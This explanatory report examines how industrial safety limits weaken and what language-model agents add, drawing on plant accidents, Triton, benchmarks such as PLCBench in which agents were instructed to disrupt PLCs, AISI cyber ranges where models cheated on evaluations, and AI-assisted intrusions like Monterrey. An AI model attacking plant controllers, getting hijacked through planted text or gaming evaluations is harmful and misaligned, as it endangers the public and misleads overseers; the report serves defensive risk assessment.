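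Some operators were used to bypassing the interlock. In earlier start-ups the vessel's heater had often failed to reach the required temperature, so they overrode the interlock and opened the valve slightly early. This had worked because the shortfall was small. But a bypass removes the limit entirely, however large the shortfall, so the interlock gave no protection on the night when the vessel was far from ready.

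The plant's hazard study could have caught the habit. In 2005 a team had spent 12 six-hour days on 37 parts of the process, just under two hours each. The team assumed that operators followed the procedures and that the interlocks were always active. It apparently didn't know about the problem with the heater, so it never recommended a fix.

The designers of the pressure relief system at Institute had also counted on the interlocks to keep the reaction within bounds. When the interlocks were bypassed, the relief system could not cope, even though nobody had touched it. In the boiler calculation, by contrast, the relief valve still works on 99 out of 100 demands after the SIS has failed.

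The 2005 team noticed that operators could change the old control system's program and alarm settings without authorisation, but made no recommendation about access. The CSB contradicts itself on whether the new system was any stricter. It describes a password that operators didn't have, but also blames the accident on a lack of password control. Either way, the operators were able to bypass the interlock.

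A toxic-gas monitor in the unit had also deteriorated. It began giving false alarms in May, and technicians had not repaired it by August. A broken alarm is probably more dangerous when people don't know it is broken. On the night of the explosion, the staff in the plant's emergency centre didn't know that the monitor was out of service, so they expected it to sound if it detected gas.

### Triton, 2017

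The bypasses at Institute and the missing padlock at Buncefield involved no hostile intent, but in 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, using malicious software known as Triton. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the attacks to June and August of that year. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute.

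Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, found that the plant's owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest of the plant and had left the safety controllers open to program changes. These controllers have a key switch that can block such changes while the plant is running, but Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the key was set to allow them. The product or its instructions provided for both the network separation and the key switch, so the weakness lay in how the plant used them.

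The safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down. The owner lost production but suffered no physical damage. The FBI attributes the anomaly to errors in the malicious software. An executive of Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, gives the same explanation in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. The outcome therefore depended partly on luck and partly on the good design principle that a safety controller should stop the process when it detects a fault in itself.

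When someone deliberately weakens a safeguard, the result can look much like neglect. The company that supported the plant's safety system could not at first identify the failures as an attack, and the owner called in specialists only after they recurred.

A degraded safety system may cause no symptoms. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on an official US assessment that such a system doesn't make a sound process malfunction, because it doesn't control the process. The owner may discover the weakness only when the process goes wrong for some other reason.

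The remedies restore the separation and make any loss of it visible:

- Owners should put the safety system on an isolated network, and connect the workstations that program it to nothing else.
- Data for other systems should leave through a one-way gateway.
- Controllers should be in locked cabinets, and staff should regularly audit the keys.
- Operators should get an alarm whenever a safety controller is open to changes.

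Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that intruders can't reprogram, such as relief valves. The alarm is probably the most widely useful idea, because it shows operators a weakness they would otherwise miss. Buncefield's high-level switch had no equivalent signal for a lever in the wrong position.

### What connecting a model adds

None of these plants used a language model. The argument that limits weaken faster with a model is based on official warnings, the history of other technology, and inference.

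**New standing connections** are the best documented concern, though the sources are warnings rather than reports of accidents. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI may open new attack paths reachable over the internet, and note that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. A supplier who repairs the boiler's controller remotely might connect for an hour a month, while a cloud agent that monitors the boiler around the clock needs a connection for about 730 hours a month.

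The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out without giving the AI lasting access to its systems. This works for a model that only gives advice. An agent that changes setpoints needs a path into the plant, so an owner who gives it that authority loses the protection of a purely one-way design.

**The idea that an agent's permissions grow over time** is mostly an inference. Google's cooling system went from recommending actions to controlling the cooling directly in two years, and one energy specialist expected to take people out of the loop as confidence grew. But Google made the change deliberately and added limits at the same time. There is no comparable public history of a plant gradually giving a language model more authority.

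Even an agent that gives good advice creates work, because somebody has to read each proposal and enter the change. After an operator has accepted 500 proposals in a row, the approval step begins to look like a waste of time. A manager might let the agent make small changes by itself, then larger ones, then changes on the night shift, when fewer people are available to approve them.

Suppose the food factory lets an agent move the heated tank's setpoint by at most 1 °C either way without approval. Every three months a manager sees that nothing has gone wrong and widens the range by half. After six reviews, the agent may move the setpoint by 11.4 °C. The program's ceiling still stops it at 70 °C, but it can now choose 49 °C, which is cooler than the temperature in the wrong recipe that spoiled the food. No single extension looked reckless, but the eighteen months of good results came from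 narrower ranges, so they are weak evidence about the widest one. Starting slightly early at Institute was similarly weak evidence about starting much too early.

Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding that the agent has earned them. An engineer installing an agent may give it broad access to get it working, planning to restrict that access later, as the programmers at Institute presumably meant to restore the interlock they had bypassed. A supplier's update might add a function the owner never asked for. The agencies caution that if AI vendors aren't open about their products, owners may not know about functions that make outside connections or alter normal engineering work.

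An owner can slow this growth by giving every permission an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. An owner can also compare each proposed range with the original hazard study instead of with the previous range. In the tank example, the first extension would pass either comparison, but the sixth would pass only the comparison with the fifth.

**One agent spanning separate layers** could weaken the limits. This is also an inference, and Triton is the nearest documented case. An agent is more useful when it can see more of the plant. To explain why a boiler tripped, for example, it needs data from both the control system and the SIS. Copies of the SIS's data, sent through a one-way gateway, would be enough. If the owner instead gives the agent an account on the workstation that programs the SIS, the agent links two systems that the Triton remedies would keep apart, and whoever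 misdirects it could affect both.

Gathering plant data in one place is a documented concern, and intruders are known to want such data. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information remain valuable to attackers for a long time. Pressure and temperature readings reveal less, but they may last longer than the owner intended if a developer uses them to train a model. The FBI reports that after the August attack, the Triton intruders got into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded. It is fairly safe to infer that intruders would look for similar documents in an agent's database, because an agent that answers engineers' questions needs many of the same documents.

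### Could a model find forgotten bypasses?

Models might also help restore weakened limits. A plant's records contain test dates, lists of bypasses, repair orders and shift notes, often kept in different systems and worded differently. A language model could read all of them every night, which few engineers have time to do, and report that a trip has been off for six weeks or that a valve is overdue for its test.

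The two accident investigations give the idea some support. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that a thorough defect log, properly reviewed by senior managers, would have revealed how vulnerable the depot was. At Institute, laboratory results showed that too much pesticide was passing through the process, but the staff were dealing with other start-up problems and didn't check them. A model that compared those results with the limits in the procedure could have raised the alarm hours before the explosion.

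Much of this doesn't require a language model. Later versions of Buncefield's gauge system could sound an alarm when the level reading didn't match the filling data, which would probably have exposed the stuck gauge. A simple program can compare a test date with today's date. Language models are more useful when the evidence is in free text, such as shift notes in which one supervisor writes that a gauge "stuck" and another that it "needed resetting".

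A model can find only what the records or measurements show. Buncefield's supervisors often didn't log when the gauge stuck, and the high-level switch passed its maintenance tests. A model relying on those tests would have reported that the switch worked, and might have made managers more confident in it. A technician who understood the switch's lever could have found the fault by looking at it.

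Known problems can also go unfixed. People at Buncefield knew about the dead switches and kept using the tanks. In 2006, Bayer introduced a tracking system that automatically notified the people responsible for safety actions and required managers to approve each completed one. A 2007 review found that old deficiencies in tracking remained, and at the time of Bayer's explosion some actions, including revising the unit's operating procedures, were more than nine months overdue. Better reminders would probably have changed little unless somebody had the time and authority to act on them.

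These cases suggest that a model could help, but they don't measure how many forgotten bypasses it would find in a real plant or how many false reports it would produce. An owner could test this by hiding a few harmless discrepancies in a copy of the records and comparing the model's findings with those of an experienced engineer. False reports would matter a good deal, since they may lead staff to ignore all of the model's reports, as they would an unreliable alarm.

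The search needs only read access, so the owner can get most of the benefit while giving the agent very little leverage. The plant can send out copies of its records through a one-way gateway, and a technician can check each finding at the equipment. The resulting list of disabled safeguards needs the same protection as the maintenance schedule. Letting the agent remove bypasses by itself would be risky, because if it restored the boiler's trip while a technician still had the pressure sensors disassembled, the SIS could treat the missing signals as a fault and shut off steam to the whole factory.

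## What tests of agents on industrial equipment have measured

In 2026 several groups instructed language-model agents to disrupt industrial equipment in laboratories and simulations, and counted how often the agents succeeded. The tests covered different parts of the route from an office computer to a moving machine, so "success" refers to quite different results.

### Real controllers, simulated processes

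The most detailed of these tests is *PLCBench*, which researchers at Zhejiang University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and the University of Bristol released in August. They connected four commercial PLCs to a computer that simulated a physical process. The simulation sent each PLC the sensor values that real equipment would send, and the PLC's commands changed the simulated process. In this arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop, the PLCs behave as they would in a plant, but an agent that succeeds can't damage real equipment.

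Each agent began with a network connection to one PLC. It received the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It had 100 actions and one hour to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered. It could change values that the control program uses but not the program itself, so the test did not cover engineering authority.

Five models each attempted four processes on all four PLCs three times, for a total of 240 runs. Before these runs, the researchers let every pairing of PLC and process run for an hour without an agent, to confirm that the harmful state didn't arise by itself. They then ran a script on each pairing, written with full knowledge of the set-up, to confirm that the harmful state was possible. They restored the controller and the process after each run so that no agent benefited from changes an earlier one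 had made.

Each run's score came from fixed rules applied to recordings of network traffic, records of the PLC's stored values and the simulation's log. Agents' claims of success did not affect the score, and no language model acted as a judge.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
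| Changed a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents produced a sustained physical effect in 31 per cent of runs, including at least one run on every pairing of PLC and process.

### Where the runs stopped

Of the 165 unsuccessful runs, 98 ended before the agent got a valid reading. Of those, 96 were on the same two PLCs, where the agents had trouble working out how to communicate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got a reading in 16 of its 24 runs on this pair, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight of 24. The other three models got none in their combined 72 runs.

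An unfamiliar interface slows an agent down but can't be relied on to stop it. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that had one common interface, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and sustained the harmful effect in half of them. *PLCBench* therefore treats the difficulty as one that better models will overcome, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and the three weakest models supports that view.

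In 137 of the 142 runs where an agent obtained a valid reading, it went on to change a value that the control loop uses. The researchers had deliberately left those values writable, so this rate describes their laboratory, not the average plant. However, a real PLC that accepts writes from any computer on its network would be similarly exposed.

Another 62 runs changed a relevant value and still failed. In 22 of them, the process never stayed abnormal for five seconds. In the other 40 it did, but the agent couldn't reach or hold the full harmful state. The control loop kept correcting the disturbance, and the program's protective logic sometimes counteracted it too. The hardest process required the agent to hold several linked quantities in a particular combination. On that process, 11 of 33 runs with a relevant change succeeded, compared with 25 of 34 on the easiest.

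The models differed so much that the overall figure of 31 per cent describes none of them well, except by coincidence Gemini:

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | PLC and process pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
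| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 turned 38 of its 40 relevant changes into a sustained effect, while the other four models together did so with 37 of 97. The physics of the process and the control program's protection therefore rarely stopped GPT-5.5, and eight of its ten failures happened because it could not communicate with the PLC. The scoring counts a model's refusal to take part as a failure, so a low score may partly reflect unwillingness.

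### What better process data changed

The researchers repeated 90 of the runs with more information about the process: intermediate measurements, the state of the control loops and short summaries of recent behaviour. They used only three of the four processes and the two PLCs that agents had little trouble communicating with.

All the agents could read from the PLC even without the extra data. Among runs in which an agent made a relevant change, the share that sustained the harmful effect rose from 44 per cent (38 of 86) to 64 per cent (57 of 89) with the extra data. The agents could see more of the effects of their changes and correct them, much as a control loop does.

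This suggests that read access can add to the danger. Extra readings don't enlarge the set of physical states that an agent's commands can reach, but they make the agent more likely to find the worst of them. A stolen copy of last month's measurements would probably help less than the live data in this experiment. If an owner gives one agent both a detailed live feed and a tool for writing values, anyone who hijacks it gets the combination that did best in the test.

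### Limits on one quantity at a time

The control programs in *PLCBench* had protective logic that acted when a single quantity reached an extreme value. This logic did not cover two kinds of harmful state. Some began before a quantity reached its limit, so an agent could hold the process there without triggering the protection. Others were combinations of values that no single limit described.

Separate alarms can miss a harmful combination of conditions. Suppose the food factory's flour store has one alarm for temperature and another for humidity. If the air stays slightly below both limits for a month, neither alarm sounds, but the flour may still go mouldy.

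The researchers don't blame the PLCs' manufacturers for the gaps, which are in programs used for the benchmark. A thorough hazard study of a real plant might have found some of them, because designers of safety systems already have to look for states that are dangerous only in combination. But the people who do these studies usually consider what a fault could plausibly cause, while an agent with a harmful goal can search for an uncovered state on purpose.

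The researchers make four proposals for protection:

- **Restrict access to the controllers.** Owners should let only approved computers connect to a PLC's engineering services, require authentication where the equipment supports it, and monitor failed connection attempts.
- **Check writes that can affect the process.** A policy should limit which values each session may change, and reject changes that conflict with the operating mode or the current state of the process.
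- **Guard hazardous regions as well as extreme values.** Where the consequences justify it, independent safety mechanisms should not depend on values that someone can change through the same interface.
- **Separate detailed monitoring data from permission to write.** Operators should keep their data, but access to it shouldn't bring write access with it.

Nobody has yet tested these measures against the agents. The proposal for independent safety mechanisms looks the most durable, because a relief valve works equally well however capable the model is. Checking writes depends on somebody having thought of the right rule. Monitoring connections should expose an unfamiliar computer that keeps trying, if anyone is watching, because most PLCs exchange data with the same few computers every day and GPT-5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions.

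*PLCBench* did not measure how operators would respond, whether real equipment would have been damaged, or how the rest of a site would have been affected. Operators would presumably have stopped some of the runs. The other two omissions mean that the real harm could be greater or smaller than the results suggest. Thirty seconds in an abnormal state might ruin one machine and leave another unharmed, and neighbouring units might absorb a disturbance or pass it on.

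### A simulated industrial network

An agent in *PLCBench* starts next to the controller. An intruder would usually have to cross the office network first, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested that part of the route using cyber ranges. AISI builds these simulated networks with weaknesses arranged into a chain of steps, and the attacker starts with initial access and has to complete them all. One range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

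In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had failed to complete Cooling Tower, although it was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got stuck in Cooling Tower's office IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT. GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT steps, according to The Decoder, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet completed the range.

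Weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The model had the same name as in April, and the only difference behind the new result was a later stage of training. A plant owner who relies on a published test therefore needs to know which version the testers used and when.

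If the ten attempts were a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and expected results to keep improving with more.

The range was an easier target than a well-run plant. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The published result counts completed attack chains but does not measure how large or long-lasting any physical change would have been. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to check how a model succeeded before relying on its success rate.

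AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer result for Cooling Tower, but it has published one for a harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Zero Energy has stronger security than the 32-step range, and its designers didn't build in a route for the attacker to find.

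*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated enterprise network, not the industrial system its name suggests. It is still relevant to plants because the models tested in the spring failed in the office part of Cooling Tower, not at the controls. Models that can get through a hardened office network would probably do better in that part too. An owner who relies on the office network as the main barrier to the PLCs can expect less protection from it than in April.

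### Eight goals out of eight

Booz Allen, an American consulting and technology company, tested AI models in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory with physical equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised computer at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved equipment.

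Moving real equipment provides evidence that neither AISI's ranges nor a simulated process can. How much physical leverage it demonstrates depends on which safeguards the laboratory contained. If a motor turns on a bench with no interlocks, the test shows that a command arrived and took effect. It would show much more if a valve opened despite a working interlock, a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) and an operator at the screen. "Adapted when blocked" implies some obstacles, but getting past a firewall rule is very different from getting past a safety trip.

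Before applying the result to a plant, an owner would want to know whether anyone in the laboratory was allowed to intervene, how far and for how long the equipment moved, and whether that movement would have harmed a real process. The owner would also want to know who chose the eight objectives and how hard they were. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, eight successes out of eight would still be compatible with a true success rate of 69 per cent. Because a company picks its scenarios rather than sampling them at random, the true rate could be even lower.

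Booz Allen sells Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attackers, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. This doesn't mean the measurements are false, but it is a reason to want the test repeated by someone with no commercial interest in the result, in a laboratory whose safeguards are documented.

The 16 minutes taken to cross the network may be the most useful number for defenders, because it doesn't depend on what the equipment did afterwards. If an agent can cross that fast, a response that begins the next morning is too late to keep it away from the controllers. Protection then depends entirely on barriers that work without anyone making a decision, such as one-way gateways and interlocks.

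### What each test counts as success

Frenos, a security company, tested whether ten unnamed models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Researchers gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to put the steps together. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced a complete plan in about 90 per cent of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in 18 to 32 per cent. The test involved no equipment, so a plan could count as complete even if it would have failed on a real system.

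Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to re-create attacks on a model water treatment plant so that protection teams could study them. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Part of that speed came from tools the researchers had written for Claude in advance. The estimate measures labour saved, not how often an attack would work.

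| Test | Where the agent started | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLCBench* | Connected to a real PLC | Harmful state in a simulated process for 30 seconds | 75 of 240 runs |
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Inside a simulated network | Completing the chain of steps | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen, in Townsend | At the edge of a laboratory network | Meeting the scenario's objectives | All objectives in 8 scenarios |
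| Frenos, in Sabin | With information about a target | A complete written plan | About 90% for three of ten models |
| Pacific Northwest, in Anthropic | With ready-made tools and a model plant | Time to reconstruct an attack | 3 hours instead of weeks |

*PLCBench* comes closest of the five to measuring leverage, because only it defines success as a physical state that lasts. But it mainly records whether the agent reached a particular state, and doesn't measure how far beyond that state the agent could have gone or how hard the change would have been to undo.

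Multiplying AISI's 30 per cent for crossing a network by GPT-5.5's 79 per cent for disturbing a process does not give a reliable estimate of how often an agent would do both. The figures come from different models on unrelated systems, and Cooling Tower already includes an industrial part, so the product, about 24 per cent, would count some of the difficulty twice.

### Why a success rate is not an accident rate

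An accident rate counts events per year, whereas these tests count successes per attempt. For an intruder's agent, the two are related roughly as follows:

accidents per year = times per year that an agent reaches the controller × share of those in which it sustains a harmful effect × probability that the remaining safeguards fail

*PLCBench* estimates only the middle factor, the agent's success rate. Suppose that an intruder's agent reaches the food factory's boiler controls once in 50 years, that it matches GPT-5.5's 79 per cent, and that the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The boiler would then have an accident about once in 630,000 years. An agent that always succeeded would shorten that only to 500,000 years. If an agent with the 79 per cent success rate could also reprogram the SIS, leaving the relief valve as the only safeguard, the interval would fall to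 about 6,300 years.

The frequencies in this example are invented, and a determined intruder could do better than they suggest by waiting until the SIS is bypassed. A more capable model would probably also reach the controls more often. But the example shows why a large gain on a benchmark, from 31 to 79 per cent, can matter less to a plant than one connection to a safety controller.

The selection of test cases also raises the success rates. *PLCBench* included only pairings that passed the check with the fully informed script, which excluded any system whose safeguards made the harmful state unreachable. The 31 per cent is therefore a success rate against systems already known to be vulnerable, and it does not show how many real plants are. An owner can find out whether a plant is vulnerable only by examining it.

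Repeating an attempt helped less than the average success rate would suggest. If every run had the same 31 per cent chance, three tries would succeed at least once 68 per cent of the time. Only 38 of the 80 combinations of model, PLC and process (48 per cent) had at least one success in three tries. The others often failed because the model couldn't communicate with the PLC at all. An intruder who fails three times with one model may fail again with it, but succeed on the first try with a better one.

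The researchers ordered the models to cause harm, so the rates indicate what might happen if somebody used planted text to hijack an agent that its owner had connected on purpose, if the agent had similar access. They can't predict how often such an agent would cause harm by mistake while doing an ordinary task.

The success rates can also understate the disruption an agent causes. Sabin points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. In *PLCBench*, 40 runs held the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds but still counted as failures. In a plant with a sensitive safety system, some of those runs might have triggered an emergency shutdown, as the Triton intruders' mistakes did in 2017.

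## What real intrusions have achieved

Real intrusions show how often intruders get into plants and what staff do next, which laboratory success rates don't. The public record is short and probably incomplete. Most known cases involved no AI, so they provide a baseline for judging the few that did.

### Lasting damage

In early 2000, Vitek Boden repeatedly stopped sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, and kept alarms from reaching the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Boden had worked for the company that installed the radio-controlled equipment, and the local council had turned him down for a job. He could command the controllers at the pumping stations (level 1).

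The trouble lasted about two months. The control system was new, so the staff first looked for faults in it. The spills ended when police stopped Boden's car and found a computer and radio equipment in it. No safeguard in the sewage equipment had stopped the spills. Like the tunnel's ventilation fan, a sewage pump protects people only while it runs, so Boden could cause harm just by stopping it.

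Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, also reached level 1. It infected the PLCs that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although the plant's network was isolated from the internet. Booz Allen notes that it destroyed equipment while operators saw false sensor data. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The operators could do little with false readings, but the plant consisted of thousands of small machines, and Iran replaced the broken ones and kept enriching uranium.

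Both attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the equipment. Boden gained it through his job. Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, reportedly tested the software on similar centrifuges first.

### Switching things off

Interrupting a service usually takes less knowledge of the process. On 23 December 2015, intruders used the supervisory systems (level 2) of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to disconnect substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Crews restored power by going to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. They could do this because the lines and transformers were undamaged. The control centres took much longer to recover, and crews were still operating some equipment manually months later.

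On 29 December 2025, ten years after the Ukrainian power cuts, intruders attacked several Polish energy sites during a spell of snow and frost. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, covers most of the attacks. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the intruders disabled the controllers that connect each site to the grid company. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity.

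CERT Polska thinks the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation as well. But the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped, because their combined output that day was too small to affect its stability. The rest of the power system therefore limited the physical effect, and the intruders could not have changed that by sending commands to wind farms.

The intruders also tried to destroy data on the computers of a large heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. Security software stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where it had already begun, and stopped a second attempt that day. Signs of intruders in the plant's network went back to March, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people.

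The intruders got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they stopped several PLCs and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, the staff began resetting the PLCs and reloading their programs from backups, while the intruders were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

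Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant first blamed them and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks. The delay didn't matter much because reloading the programs was the right response either way. At Maroochy, the same kind of mistake let the intruder continue for weeks.

The intruders had also spent about a week exploring the smaller plant's network beforehand, which gave its owner time to notice them. CERT Polska recommends that owners monitor for unusual traffic and treat private mobile networks shared with other energy sites as no more trustworthy than the internet.

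### Water systems in the summer of 2026

A wave of attacks on American water utilities began in late July 2026. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Intruders cut utilities off from programmable logic controllers that were reachable over the internet. The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

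The pump at the treatment plant stopped in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the town drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. The tank gave them time to do this, much as the slow heating of the water does at the food factory.

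The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. It also depended on what the PLC did. Losing a PLC that only monitors equipment leaves the equipment running, as at the Polish wind farms, while losing one that controls a pump may stop the pump.

These attacks combined the speed of level 1 with a breadth more typical of higher levels. The FBI and EPA suggest the attacks spread this widely partly because outside suppliers had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. A weakness in one utility's network could therefore exist at many others. At least one organisation also found changed control programs at several of its sites, which means the intruders had engineering authority there.

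SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* reports attacks in at least 12 states but no confirmed disruption of water supplies. That is hard to reconcile with the official reports of pressure loss, unless "disruption" means taps ran dry. By mid-August the US government had not officially named a culprit, though experts suspected Iran. The FBI and EPA don't mention AI in their notice.

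### A stop ordered by the owner, and a disputed attack

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware on its business computers (levels 4 and 5) and shut down the pipeline, largely to keep the intruders from reaching the control systems. The shutdown lasted about five days, and many filling stations ran out of petrol as drivers rushed to fill up.

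The intruders sent no command to a pump or valve, but the fuel would have kept flowing if they had not broken in. They therefore had considerable physical leverage, as measured by comparing events with and without the intrusion. That leverage came from the owner's uncertainty about how far they had got. Such intruders have much less leverage over an owner who can quickly confirm that the plant network is clean, or disconnect it and keep running.

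In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote access to raise the sodium hydroxide setpoint at Oldsmar's water treatment plant. The chemical makes water less acidic but is dangerous in large amounts. An operator saw the change and reversed it almost immediately. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other sensors would have raised an alarm.

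Two years after the Oldsmar incident, the former city manager called it a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The incident is therefore poor evidence that intruders can poison a town's water or that operators catch them. The limit on the physical effect is less disputed, because a wrong setpoint takes just as long to affect tap water whether an intruder or an employee entered it.

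### Intrusions that used AI

On the day of the attacks on Polish energy sites, the intruders also ran a script to destroy files at a manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one of the script's functions, which differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments. The function was apparently meant to save time but made the script slower.

Models did much more in an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes what the company learned from more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written scripts. The unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the work and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen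 data.

After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the intruder had Claude explore it. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to attack industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude still identified a server that connected the office network to plant systems and flagged it as an important target. This took hours, and Dragos says a person would normally need much longer.

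An ordinary login stopped the intruder's attempts to get into that server. Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had breached the plant network, so the intrusion reached the business levels and had no known physical effect. The model's suggestion still changed the intruder's aim, though a better-informed intruder might have looked for the server without it.

Six months later, American agencies reported that intruders were using AI-written scripts against the controllers themselves. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 19 August 2026) describes how the intruders disguise these scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change values in PLCs, and the targeted PLC models include safety controllers. The agencies think the intruders are probably exploring and testing to prepare to cause disruption later.

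When the agencies call this an active threat and "not a theoretical risk", they are describing the intruders' activity, since the advisory presents physical effects only as possibilities. NSA (2026) uses the same conditional wording in its announcement, and SecurityWeek points out that the agencies mention no high-impact attack. The intruders have apparently reached level 1, but there is no confirmed physical effect.

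Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) describes the activity as probably linked to the attacks on water utilities. If so, AI may have contributed to pressure losses and floods. But the link is the magazine's inference, and the FBI had seen the water attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers.

| Case | Lowest level reached | What physically happened | What limited or ended it |
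|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | 1 | Repeated sewage spills | An arrest |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | 1 | Destroyed centrifuges | Replacement machines |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 2 | Power cuts of up to six hours | Crews working by hand |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 4 | Owner stopped the pipeline | Owner restarted it |
| Oldsmar, 2021 (disputed) | 2 | A setpoint changed briefly | An operator |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | 1 | Lost remote control, no lost output | Sites ran without it |
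| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | 1 | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Staff reloaded backups |
| US water utilities, 2026 | 1 | Pressure loss and flooding | Manual operation, stored water |
| Monterrey, 2026 (with AI) | 4 | Nothing known | A login |
| August 2026 advisory (with AI) | 1 | Nothing confirmed | Not reported |

How far an intruder got into a system is a poor predictor of the harm. The intrusion at Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies to a large region, although the intruders never got near a controller. Intruders at 30 Polish wind and solar farms disabled controllers but did not stop any generation.

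### Does specialist knowledge still protect plants?

Security specialists disagree about how much AI has helped intruders. Dragos holds that current models speed up known methods and make plant systems more visible to intruders already in the office network, but provide no new capability specific to industrial systems. It says that some public discussion has exaggerated the danger, and that it has not found autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in its investigations.

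Others argue that AI is removing the protection plants had because few people understood their equipment. The agencies behind the August advisory say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts. *PLCBench* and Booz Allen's laboratory test support this view, because the agents had to work out unfamiliar industrial systems for themselves and still changed a simulated process or moved real equipment.

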